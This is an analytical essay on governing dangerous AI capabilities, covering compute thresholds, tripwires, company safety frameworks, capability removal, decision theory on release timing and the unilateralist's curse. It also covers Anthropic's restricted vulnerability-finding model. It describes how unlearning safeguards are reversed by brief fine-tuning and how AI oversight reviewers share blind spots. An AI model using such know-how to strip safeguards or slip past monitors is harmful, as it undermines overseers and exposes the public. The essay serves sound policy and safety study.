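American atomic law avoids having to describe discoveries that nobody has made yet. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers information about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them and using that material to generate power. Such information is "born secret", meaning that it is restricted from the moment it exists, even if its discoverer has never worked for the government and no official has seen it. It stays restricted until officials act to release it.

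The law's advantage is that it required no forecasting. Its 1946 definition already covered the design of the hydrogen bomb when physicists worked it out in 1951.

Such a broad category produces a huge number of false alarms, because it includes everything harmless in the subject until an official releases it. Reactor engineering fell under the same restriction as bomb design, and Congress did not open the field to private companies until 1954. The rule also applies to people who know no secrets, but it could not stop them from working out restricted information for themselves. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The article's author, Howard Morland, had pieced the explanation together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after about six months, when a newspaper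 printed a letter with much of the same information.

A similar rule for software might cover all information on how to make programs do things their makers did not intend. It would cover new kinds of exploit without anyone having to predict them, but it would also cover every report of a security flaw. Each flaw would then stay secret, and perhaps unrepaired, until an official cleared the report. Physical obstacles also reinforced atomic secrecy. A country that knows how to build a bomb still needs uranium and large plants that other countries can spot, whereas a person who knows how to write an exploit needs only a computer. A born-secret rule for software would therefore probably cause more false alarms than the atomic one and prevent less harm.

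### Computing power as a stand-in for ability

Lawmakers who wanted to regulate the most capable AI models needed a trigger that they could check before anyone had tested the model. They chose the amount of computation that goes into training. For a language model, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's law on frontier models starts at 10^26.

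| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above the EU line? | Above the California line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Before training starts, a developer knows how many parameters a model will have (N) and how many tokens it will be trained on (D), and the estimate of training computation based on them doesn't depend on how skilfully anyone writes prompts. But nothing special happens to a model at the threshold of 10^25 operations. The amount of computation predicts a model's average error quite well but its particular skills badly, so two models on the same side of the threshold may differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

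The threshold misses models that become more capable after training, or that reach the same ability with less computation. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold. With one of the fivefold gains that Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated, the model would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original computation, far more than fine-tuning typically takes. Developers also keep finding more efficient training methods, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable each year.

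The computation threshold also produces false alarms, since a wasteful developer can cross it with a mediocre model. EU law allows for both kinds of mistake. A developer can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite the computation used to train it, and the Commission can designate a model because of what it can do, as CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* points out. This seems a sensible use of a crude measure. The amount of computation determines which developers have to examine their models closely, and they and the Commission then have to work out how dangerous each model is.

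### Thresholds for particular abilities

AI companies have mostly named the abilities they are worried about. In a typical safety framework, a company promises to have certain protections in place if a model reaches a capability threshold, or else to delay the model. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls such thresholds tripwires and offers criteria for choosing them. A tripwire should correspond to a plausible way of doing great damage, with a real chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. The protections should also be hard to put in place, because people can adopt easy ones when the need arises. AI that helps with fraud may fail the damage test, since banks would improve their fraud detection after the first incidents.

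Karnofsky proposed six tripwires. Two are advising a non-expert on making a chemical or biological weapon and helping a moderately funded state program make far worse ones. Another two are strengthening a state's cyberattack operations and greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new vulnerabilities. The last two are making persuasion much cheaper and automating AI research.

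Sixteen months after Karnofsky published that list, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting new vulnerabilities. Karnofsky had named the right kind of ability, though nobody could have said in 2024 which flaws the model would find. A company that had adopted the tripwire would have had more than a year to prepare.

Listing a dangerous ability doesn't settle how to recognise it. Karnofsky criticised early company frameworks for phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which leave a lot of room for interpretation. He proposes a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For weapons, the test might be whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making one. Such a test is expensive, but researchers can design cheaper tests to predict its result, since a model that fails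 an easy prerequisite will presumably fail the full task. Karnofsky argues that if a model passes the limit eval, the developer should assume it may well have the dangerous ability, because no harder test is available.

Companies also disagree about what to list. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework but dropped the category in April 2025. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. One of the two companies is probably making a mistake, but so far there is little evidence about which.

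*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Most companies had plans for named dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity.

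These scores are based on documents, and a company may do more than it writes down. The standard is also strict for such a young industry, and it comes from the group's own earlier work. Even so, a near-zero score on unknown risks is hard to excuse, because looking for them can be simple. A company can give people with varied expertise several weeks with a model and ask them what harm they could do with it, without giving them a list of dangers to look for. An invitation to think about misuse was enough to lead the drug researchers to discover that their software could design nerve agents.

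Some rules reach beyond a fixed list of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's 2025 framework includes "research categories" for possible dangers that the company doesn't yet understand well enough to set thresholds for. Because these categories are named, they help more with poorly understood risks than with unimagined ones. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes further. It requires every signatory to assess four named risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation) and to look for other large-scale risks from its models, for example to public health or fundamental rights. According to CMS, a signatory may put a model on the EU market only if it judges the overall risk acceptable.

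A list with an open-ended part is in principle much better than a closed list, but the open-ended part will be harder to enforce. A regulator can easily check whether a company ran a biology test, but it is nearly impossible to show that the company should have thought of a danger no one else had. Companies will therefore probably put most of their effort into the named risks, where an inspector can catch failures.

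Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework. The fines make developers' promises more credible, but they also give developers a reason to promise less, or to write "may consider" instead of "will".

### The biology threshold and Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known kinds of weapon and a higher one for novel weapons. In September 2026, in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a step change in advance.

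Mowshowitz's doubt seems justified. The danger is already on the list here, so the weakness is in the testing. A test result applies only to the model tested, and Mythos Preview did not share Claude Opus 4.6's weakness at writing exploits. Biology is also harder to test than computer security. A program can check in seconds whether an exploit works, but nobody can responsibly ask a model for a new pathogen and then make it to see whether it works. Testers have to use substitutes, such as written problems and safe laboratory work, and guess how well these predict the real ability. These limits are a reason not to apply Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.2 to the next model, though it may still be right about Mythos 5.2.

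Developers have dealt with the lower threshold by acting before they are sure. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added stronger protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon, according to a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Under this approach, a company has to show that a model is safe enough to go without the stronger protections, so uncertainty leads to more protection and more false alarms.

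There is weak evidence that this may have been a false alarm. The trial with 153 novices, which used models from the same three companies, found no clear benefit on the core laboratory tasks, though it could not rule out a moderate one. Even a false alarm would have done fairly little harm, since the companies could keep selling the models with the extra protections in place. The same policy would do much more harm if withholding the model were the only adequate protection.

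### Removing a capability by name

If developers know which ability they want to keep out of a model, they can try to remove it instead of guarding it. One method is unlearning, in which developers train a finished model further on two collections of text. They push it towards useless answers on material about the dangerous topic and train it to behave as before on everything else. But the knowledge often seems to remain in the weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite research in which people reversed unlearning by fine-tuning a model on fewer than 100 examples. Unlearning is therefore a weak safeguard for models with open weights, which anyone can fine-tune.

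Data filtering works earlier, by removing text about the topic before training so that the model never learns it. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering out text related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the knowledge, as an attacker might, by training the models on such text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, while safeguards added after training had seldom withstood more than a few dozen steps. They saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

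These results are impressive, but a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. A model of 6.9 billion parameters is also very small by current standards, and a larger one might infer more of the missing knowledge from the remaining data. Bengio, Clare and colleagues also note that leading developers' training collections are so large that nobody can be sure they have removed every harmful document.

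Igor Shilov and colleagues tried to make removal less sensitive to such mistakes in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). During training, they let text labelled as dangerous change only a set-aside group of weights, which they deleted afterwards. They tested the method by removing biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, the method gave a better balance than filtering between what the model lost and what it kept. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard form of unlearning. Still, the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026) described careful filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to strip from a released model.

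All of these methods require developers to specify the dangerous capability first, so they know which documents to remove and which questions to test the model on afterwards. For filtering, they must do this before training begins, when nobody has seen the model do anything. If testers find an unexpected danger in the finished model, the developer has to filter the data again and repeat the training, which is very expensive for a leading model.

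Even a capability that can be named in advance can be impossible to remove without harming useful ones. Finding security flaws depends on understanding how programs work, which many customers pay for. The drug company could not have removed its software's ability to recognise toxic molecules without making it worse at designing safe medicines. By contrast, much of the detailed knowledge behind biological weapons is specialised, and most users will never miss it. Filtering is therefore most promising for a narrow body of knowledge with few other uses, and biology may be an unusually favourable case.

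### Why write a list at all

The main argument for listing dangerous capabilities in advance, despite so many errors in both directions, is that a company with a finished model has a great deal of money at stake. If it decides only then what counts as too dangerous, a higher threshold means more revenue. A year earlier, the company doesn't know whether a threshold will hold back its own products or a competitor's, so it can judge the danger more fairly. It also has time to build protections, some of which are slow to develop, such as security good enough to stop a determined thief from stealing the model's weights.

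Karnofsky adds that developers are building larger models without waiting for agreement about the risks, so they should not wait for it before committing to protections. A rough list that they revise as they learn is better than a thorough one that arrives too late. This argument is strong as long as the revisions follow the evidence. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders often could not tell whether a company had learned something or was backing down. A company that can quietly rewrite its threshold just before a model reaches it loses most of the advantage of setting one early.

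International lists, by contrast, are slow to correct. No single company can loosen a Wassenaar entry, but correcting a bad one took four years, and several generations of AI models can be released and replaced in that time. A reasonable compromise would be to let companies tighten a threshold at once, but require them to publish their reasons and wait some months before loosening one. That would slow the correction of false alarms, but it would prevent a company from loosening a threshold in the week before a launch.

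Even with a good list, somebody has to decide what each item covers. Karnofsky's six tripwires don't mention breaking encryption, yet in 2026 AI models found weaknesses in cryptography that their developers have kept secret. These weaknesses could count as valuable new cyber vulnerabilities, which are on the list. But a company that had tested for that tripwire with browser flaws and simulated networks would have measured a different skill, and might have learned very little about whether its model was about to find a mathematical weakness in a cipher.

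## How to decide before the facts are known

A developer usually has to decide whether to release a finished model while still unsure what it can do and who would misuse it. Decision theory can show how long it is worth waiting to learn more. It can also show why several careful developers may together do something that most of them think is a mistake.

### The value of keeping an option open

Economists worked out the value of waiting by studying land. The owner of a wild valley can put off building until next year, but cannot get the wild valley back after building on it. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and work by Claude Henry in the same year showed that an owner who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to build now.

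Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument with two periods. An owner who doesn't build in the first period can choose again in the second. There are three totals to compare:

- Build now: B₁(build) + E[B₂(build)]
- Leave it, then choose after learning: B₁(leave) + E[max(B₂(leave), B₂(build))]
- Leave it, then choose without learning: B₁(leave) + max(E[B₂(leave)], E[B₂(build)])

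B₁ and B₂ are the benefits in the two periods, and E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The second total is never smaller than the third, because an owner who learns the facts first can pick the better choice in each case instead of making one choice for all of them. The difference between them is the option value, which doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk. Planners have often overlooked it by treating an uncertain benefit as if it were certain to equal its average, and Fisher admits doing the same.

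A developer who releases copies of a program is like the owner who builds. Suppose the program's capability has a 10 percent chance of being harmful. Releasing the program brings a gain of 10 if the capability is harmless and a loss of 50 if it is harmful. Delaying the release for testing reduces the gain by 1.

- Release now: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4
- Wait for a perfect test: 0.9 × 9 = 8.1
- Wait and learn nothing, then release: 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 50 = 3.1

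The perfect test raises the value of waiting from 3.1 to 8.1, so Arrow and Fisher's option value is 5. Waiting beats releasing now by only 4.1, because the delay itself loses 0.9 on average. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) distinguishes the option value in environmental economics, which measures the value of learning (here 5), from the one Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck described for business investment, which measures the net value of holding off (here 4.1). Fisher had argued that the two were equivalent, but a developer deciding whether to wait needs the second.

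Real tests miss some harms. If a test catches harm with probability s, and the developer releases the program whenever the test finds nothing, waiting is worth 8.1 − 5(1 − s), which is better than releasing now only if s exceeds 0.18. Even a rather poor test justifies the delay here, because the possible loss is 50 times what is lost by waiting. But this result depends heavily on the 10 percent figure.

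| Chance that the capability is harmful | Release now | Wait for a perfect test | Share of harm a test must catch to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.4 | 8.9 | not worth waiting even for a perfect test |
| 2% | 8.8 | 8.8 | 98% |
| 5% | 7.0 | 8.6 | 38% |
| 10% | 4.0 | 8.1 | 18% |
| 20% | −2.0 | 7.2 | 28% |

In the last row, releasing now does more harm than good on average, so waiting for the test is worthwhile only if it is better than never releasing the program. Two people who agree about everything except whether the chance of harm is 2 or 10 percent can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to wait for a mediocre test. Nobody has a good way to tell which of them is right about a new capability. The test's success rate is also hard to know, because testers can measure it only on harmful capabilities that somebody has already thought of.

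A test that catches all harm is worth waiting for even if it wrongly blocks half of all harmless programs. More generally, if a test blocks harmless programs with probability f, waiting for it is worth 8.1(1 − f) − 5(1 − s).

These figures include everyone's losses. If the developer collects the whole gain but bears only a fifth of the loss, releasing now is worth 8 to them instead of 4, and they would wait only for a test that catches more than 90 percent of harm. A developer may therefore release too early even if they judge the risk accurately.

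### Delays that teach something

Waiting without learning or preparing is worth 3.1, which is less than releasing at once, because it only postpones the benefits. Fisher likewise concludes from the general model that an option to postpone has value only because its holder learns by waiting. The OECD lists the conditions for this value as uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to gather information. A delay can also be worthwhile if defenders use it to prepare. If they repaired enough software to cut the possible loss from 50 to 30, waiting would be worth 5.1 even if nobody learned anything about the program.

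Some dangers show up only when many people use a program. Suppose closed testing would catch just 10 percent of harm, which makes waiting worth 3.6. The developer could instead host the program for a small group first. Say this costs only 0.5 of the gain, because some people already benefit, and has an 80 percent chance of revealing any harm while the loss is still only 5. If the harm stays hidden, the developer goes on to full release and the loss is 50. The average is then

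0.9 × 9.5 − 0.1 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50) = 7.15

Staged release is much better here than closed testing or immediate release, but only because the developer can withdraw the program. If the first users had copies and passed them on, the developer would discover the harm too late to limit it, and the value of staged release would fall to 3.55. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and could not take back the versions it had published, but the earlier ones were smaller and weaker.

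Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a similar conclusion for whole economies. In their model, society learns about a technology's risks over time and does best to adopt it gradually, typically slowly at first and then faster. If the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because the technology also becomes dangerous faster, perhaps before anyone has learned how to handle it.

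The case for waiting is clearest for all-or-nothing choices. When people choose how much of something to do, the prospect of learning more doesn't always justify doing less now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it does in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to give up benefits now for benefits later.

### The unilateralist's curse

If several developers have the same capability, one developer's patience may achieve little, because the most optimistic of them decides for all. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each of N people estimates the value of an action, and each estimate is the true value plus a random error. Everyone wants what is best for all and acts if their own estimate is positive. If the action is in fact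 harmful, and each person has a probability p of wrongly judging it good, the chance that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of five independent developers has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a release safe, the chance that at least one releases is 41 percent. With twenty developers it is 88 percent. Each additional developer raises the risk, even though nobody in this model is selfish or unusually careless. A larger group's average estimate of safety tends to be more accurate, but whether a release happens depends on the most optimistic estimate, which tends to be further above the truth in a larger group.

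Bostrom and colleagues suggest the hydrogen bomb as a possible example. Before *The Progressive* published its article, perhaps four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. They think it may be too early to say whether the magazine was wrong to publish. They are more confident that Thomas Austin was wrong to release a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so before him, but one person's optimism was enough to cause a plague.

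A group can also give up too many good things if any one member can block an action, because the most pessimistic member then decides. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compared organisations in which any one person can approve a project with those in which everyone must approve it. The first kind accepts more bad projects, and the second rejects more good ones.

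Suppose each developer has a 10 percent chance of approving a harmful release and a 10 percent chance of rejecting a harmless one. The values below exclude losses from delay.

| Who decides | Harmful program gets out | Harmless program gets out | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 10% | 90% | 7.6 |
| Any one of five | 41% | over 99.9% | 7.0 |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 59% | 5.3 |
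| A majority of five | 0.9% | 99% | 8.9 |
| Any one of twenty | 88% | nearly 100% | 4.6 |

Giving each of the five developers a veto nearly eliminates harmful releases but does worse overall than letting any one of them release, because it blocks so many harmless programs. Under Sah and Stiglitz's rule for two reviewers, both should have to approve a project if the projects they disagree on would do more harm than good on average; otherwise one approval should be enough. With these error rates, a veto becomes the better choice only when the loss from a harmful release exceeds 90, so anyone who thinks the loss is in the thousands should want a veto.

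### Errors that developers share

The 41 percent figure depends on the developers making their mistakes independently. They often won't, because they use the same public benchmarks, read the same papers and hire people with similar training. In 2020, for example, every careful tester would probably have missed what step-by-step prompting could do.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a faulty test misleads every developer at once, and that if that doesn't happen, each developer has about a 5.3 percent chance of going wrong alone. Each developer still has a 10 percent chance of error in total.

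| Chance that a harmful program gets out | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five can release | 41% | 28% | 10% |
| Any one of twenty can release | 88% | 68% | 10% |
| A majority of five must agree | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |

Shared errors make the curse milder, but they also make voting much less useful. A majority vote lets through almost six times as many harmful programs when developers' errors are partly shared as when they are independent, and it is no better than asking one developer when the errors are fully shared. Nobody knows how far real developers' errors overlap. According to a comment on the essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, if most people take their view from one guru, their agreement is worth little more than the guru's opinion.

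Using AI models as reviewers may increase the overlap in reviewers' errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable language models make more similar mistakes, even after accounting for accurate models agreeing more often. If five developers each ask a leading model to check a release, they may get far fewer than five independent opinions. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) studies such committees with a version of Sah and Stiglitz's model in which the overlap in errors can differ between good and bad proposals. Committee members that make different mistakes on harmless programs might therefore still all miss the same dangerous one.

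### Can the curse be lifted?

Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. The first is for developers to share their evidence before anyone acts. This helps if one of them has seen a danger the others missed. But developers working in secret may not know who else has the capability, and describing a danger may spread it. People also often still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

A developer can instead correct for the curse without consulting others. The highest bidder at an auction has usually overestimated what the item is worth, so experienced bidders offer less than their own estimate. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the true values of possible actions vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so do people's errors in estimating them. If only one person could act, they should do so whenever their estimate is above zero. If two people could act,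 each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, above 1. Each person has to know roughly how many others could act and how independent their errors are. If the errors are shared, the extra caution mostly leads people to reject actions worth taking.

The third approach is for everyone to abide by the decision of the group or one of its members, whatever they privately think. Even letting the tallest person decide would lift the curse, cutting the chance of a wrong release from 41 percent back to 10. A majority vote does better still if people's errors are independent. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

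It would be harder to organise a fair vote among AI developers. If only companies able to release a capability can vote, the most cautious ones may be excluded because they thought it too dangerous to build. Another company might join the vote but release the capability anyway if it lost. Laws can settle the matter within one country, but release then depends on the most permissive country, just as it would otherwise depend on the most optimistic developer.

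Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but argues that institutions often deal with the problem already. A chemist who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three groups. The same concern applies to released software, because no later trial can catch a danger before people misuse a published copy.

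A more general objection is that people who defied their colleagues have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, or that pressure to conform may once have been so strong that the curse helped to balance it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that this pressure is still strong, and that people should argue from specific harms instead of a general suspicion of acting alone. It accepts caution about weapons technology, where it says people already understand the harms. This advice is reasonable for familiar weapons but offers little help with a capability whose harms nobody has identified yet.

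### Drawing from the urn

The worked case assumed a limited loss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a far greater loss in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey balls are inventions that do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

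Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, metal and a battery. A physicist who discovered this could not have persuaded colleagues to stop their research without explaining why, which would have spread the secret. Real bombs need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make, but nobody knew that before doing the physics.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make devastation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

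Past safe draws are weak evidence that future draws will be safe. By the rule of three, n safe draws rule out only risks above about 3/n per draw. If the risk were that high, the chance of at least one black ball in the next n draws would be about 95 percent. The record is also biased, because if a black ball had ended civilisation, nobody would be left to study the record. *Drawing blanks and winning* (Engler and Fischer, 2024) discusses how to quantify the risk, but any estimate depends on assumptions about balls that nobody has seen.

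Expert calculations can narrow the uncertainty, but they can also be wrong. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists correctly calculated that it would not ignite the atmosphere. Before the Castle Bravo test in 1954, they predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had expected to contribute nothing supplied much of the energy. An estimate of a small risk should therefore include the chance that the calculation is flawed. Suppose an analysis puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis is wrong and the risk is actually 1 percent. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

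Bostrom considers giving up technology in general "exceedingly unpromising" and thinks that stopping it completely would itself be a catastrophe. He prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which requires some idea in advance of which are which. He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn, where a ball's colour represents how harmful the technology turns out to be, and he supposes that the balls also have textures that give some clue to their colour. Forecasts from trends and early test results are rough clues of this kind.

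In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković argues that people should do more than look for hints that a technology is dangerous. They should map possible technologies and how each depends on the others, then identify the catastrophic ones and leave them undeveloped. To the objection that this is too hard, Ćirković replies with a list of experts who wrongly called things impossible, such as Orville Wright, who said no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris. But Wright helped invent the aeroplane and still could not foresee what it would do, so his mistake is poor evidence that anyone could draw an accurate map. A rough map could still be useful for technologies that need rare materials or large plants, but software needs neither, and its dangers often come from details too fine for such a map.

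### Openness in AI research

In an earlier paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), Bostrom asked whether AI researchers should publish their code and ideas freely. He thought more openness would probably do good in the short term by spreading useful tools. Developers could still withhold something like the code of an autonomous weapon. But basic research is seldom specific to one application. A better way for programs to learn may improve both medical software and attack software, so a rule that restricts research by its application can't be applied until somebody has chosen a use.

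Openness can also be hard to reverse, because researchers may come to expect it or developers may make promises that they cannot easily break. Bostrom notes that if opening up is easier than closing down, a plan to start open and close when the research becomes dangerous has a hidden disadvantage, because it gives up the more flexible position. Arrow and Fisher's model uses the same reasoning. But flexibility also has a drawback, because a developer who can stop sharing at any time has not credibly promised to share the benefits of advanced AI.

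The norm of openness proved easier to reverse than Bostrom feared. In 2016 OpenAI had openness "built into its brand identity", as Bostrom put it, yet three years later it held back GPT-2. But nobody could withdraw the methods that researchers had already published. A lasting commitment to openness now seems a smaller risk than each irreversible publication.

Openness also affects whether a developer can wait without losing its lead. If everyone has the same algorithms, rivals stay close behind the leader. Suppose a safety measure takes six months to build after the rest of a system is finished. A developer with a year's lead can build it and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would probably fall behind. But Bostrom also counts outside researchers as a benefit of openness, because they may be less inclined than a system's own developers to believe that it is safe. He distinguishes between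 kinds of openness, and thinks sharing safety methods is clearly good if it doesn't reveal too much else.

Bostrom's conclusion about openness depends partly on whose welfare counts. If people alive now matter most, faster progress is valuable because more of them will live to benefit from it. If future generations count equally, even a small increase in the risk of extinction may outweigh years of faster progress. But nobody knows how much openness would change that risk.

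### The case against precaution

Critics of precaution point out that the loss from waiting may be much larger than the worked case assumes. If a delay loses 5 of the 10 instead of 1, a test has to catch 90 percent of harm to justify the delay, and if the loss is above about 5.6, even a perfect test doesn't justify it. The loss could be that large if the program finds treatments for a fatal disease or repairs software during a wave of attacks. Officials probably hear less from people who miss out on such benefits than from the victims of a bad release.

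*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay written in answer to Bostrom, argues that faster invention can make the world safer because new technologies can be antidotes to old ones, as vaccines are to engineered viruses. If an urn holds one black ball and its antidote, someone who draws them one at a time has an even chance of drawing the black ball first, but drawing both at once provides the antidote in time. The essay concludes that many people should invent many things quickly.

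But an antidote has to be deployed as well as invented, as a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objected. An attacker may need to use a dangerous technology only once, while defenders may need theirs everywhere. In software, for example, an exploit works as soon as one person runs it, but a patch protects only the people who install it. The essay's author replied that an antidote should count as one only if it is cheap and powerful enough to work in time. That definition answers the objection, but it assumes that such an antidote exists for every danger, which nobody can check in advance.

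The essay's doubts about regulators are more convincing. A regulator who cannot recognise a dangerous capability will sometimes write an imprecise rule that also delays protection against it. For example, a ban on enriching uranium with lasers would stop law-abiding power companies, but perhaps not a government that wants a bomb. The early export rules on intrusion software also threatened the research that defenders depend on.

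Critics also worry about the power that precaution gives to decision-makers. Bostrom argues that a general defence against black balls that individuals could use would require constant surveillance of everyone. The essay replies that states caused the events closest to Bostrom's definition of devastation. It estimates that the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 percent of the world's people, and that the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20 percent of Cambodia's. It argues that a global state strong enough to prevent every dangerous invention could do worse. Ćirković adds that repression may also create more people who want to destroy civilisation, but the main example is fictional, a character in a novel.

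Bostrom says the protection that surveillance and world government could offer is a reason for them, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that his vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He also discusses their dangers, and some critics overstate what he recommends. Sequestering one program takes far less power than watching everybody, but officials can misuse smaller powers too. The judges in Daniel Bernstein's case feared such misuse when they objected to the government's discretion over encryption code.

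When the possible loss is extinction, arithmetic gives little guidance. A release is worthwhile on average only if the chance of harm is below G/(G + L), where G is the gain and L is the loss. In the worked case that limit is about 17 percent. If the loss is a million times the gain, the limit is about one in a million, and nobody can tell whether the chance of an unprecedented harm is above or below that. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a choice of this kind, in which governments must decide whether to sign a proposed treaty to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence. Wrongly refusing to sign could lead to human extinction, while governments that wrongly sign may lose economic, military and medical benefits and fall behind countries that stay out.

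Critics can answer this seemingly overwhelming case for signing by pointing to other small chances of enormous losses. A halt might leave humanity without the AI that would have prevented some other catastrophe, or require a government that nobody could later remove. Because these chances are as hard to estimate as the first, the result depends largely on which disasters someone includes in the calculation.

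The critics' worry about power is also an argument from option value, because a restriction that nobody can lift is irreversible. An expiry date would partly address this worry. The microbiologists' moratorium lasted less than a year, and they used the time to work out what to allow. A government can similarly make a restriction lapse unless officials publish new evidence for keeping it. The drawback, if the danger is real, is that companies that want to release the capability know when to lobby against renewal.

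## Restricting access once a dangerous capability is found

Anthropic set no end date when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but said it would offer equally capable models to everyone once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. In the meantime, it hoped defenders would repair their software before other developers built something similar.

### From internal tests to vetted partners

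Anthropic's researchers had spent about a month testing the model on real software. Carlini and colleagues describe a simple procedure in which they put a program and its source code on an isolated system without internet access and asked the model, in a single paragraph, to find a vulnerability. A fresh copy of the model then judged whether each finding was real and important. Some of the company's engineers, who had no formal training in security, asked the model to produce exploits overnight and had a complete working one by morning. This is an anecdote, and engineers at an AI company are not typical beginners, but it is more relevant to uplift than a benchmark score.

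When Anthropic announced the model on April 7, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Anyone with the same model could have looked for the unpatched ones. Carlini and colleagues expected that such models would eventually help defenders more than attackers, as fuzzers had, but thought attackers might benefit first if developers released the models carelessly.

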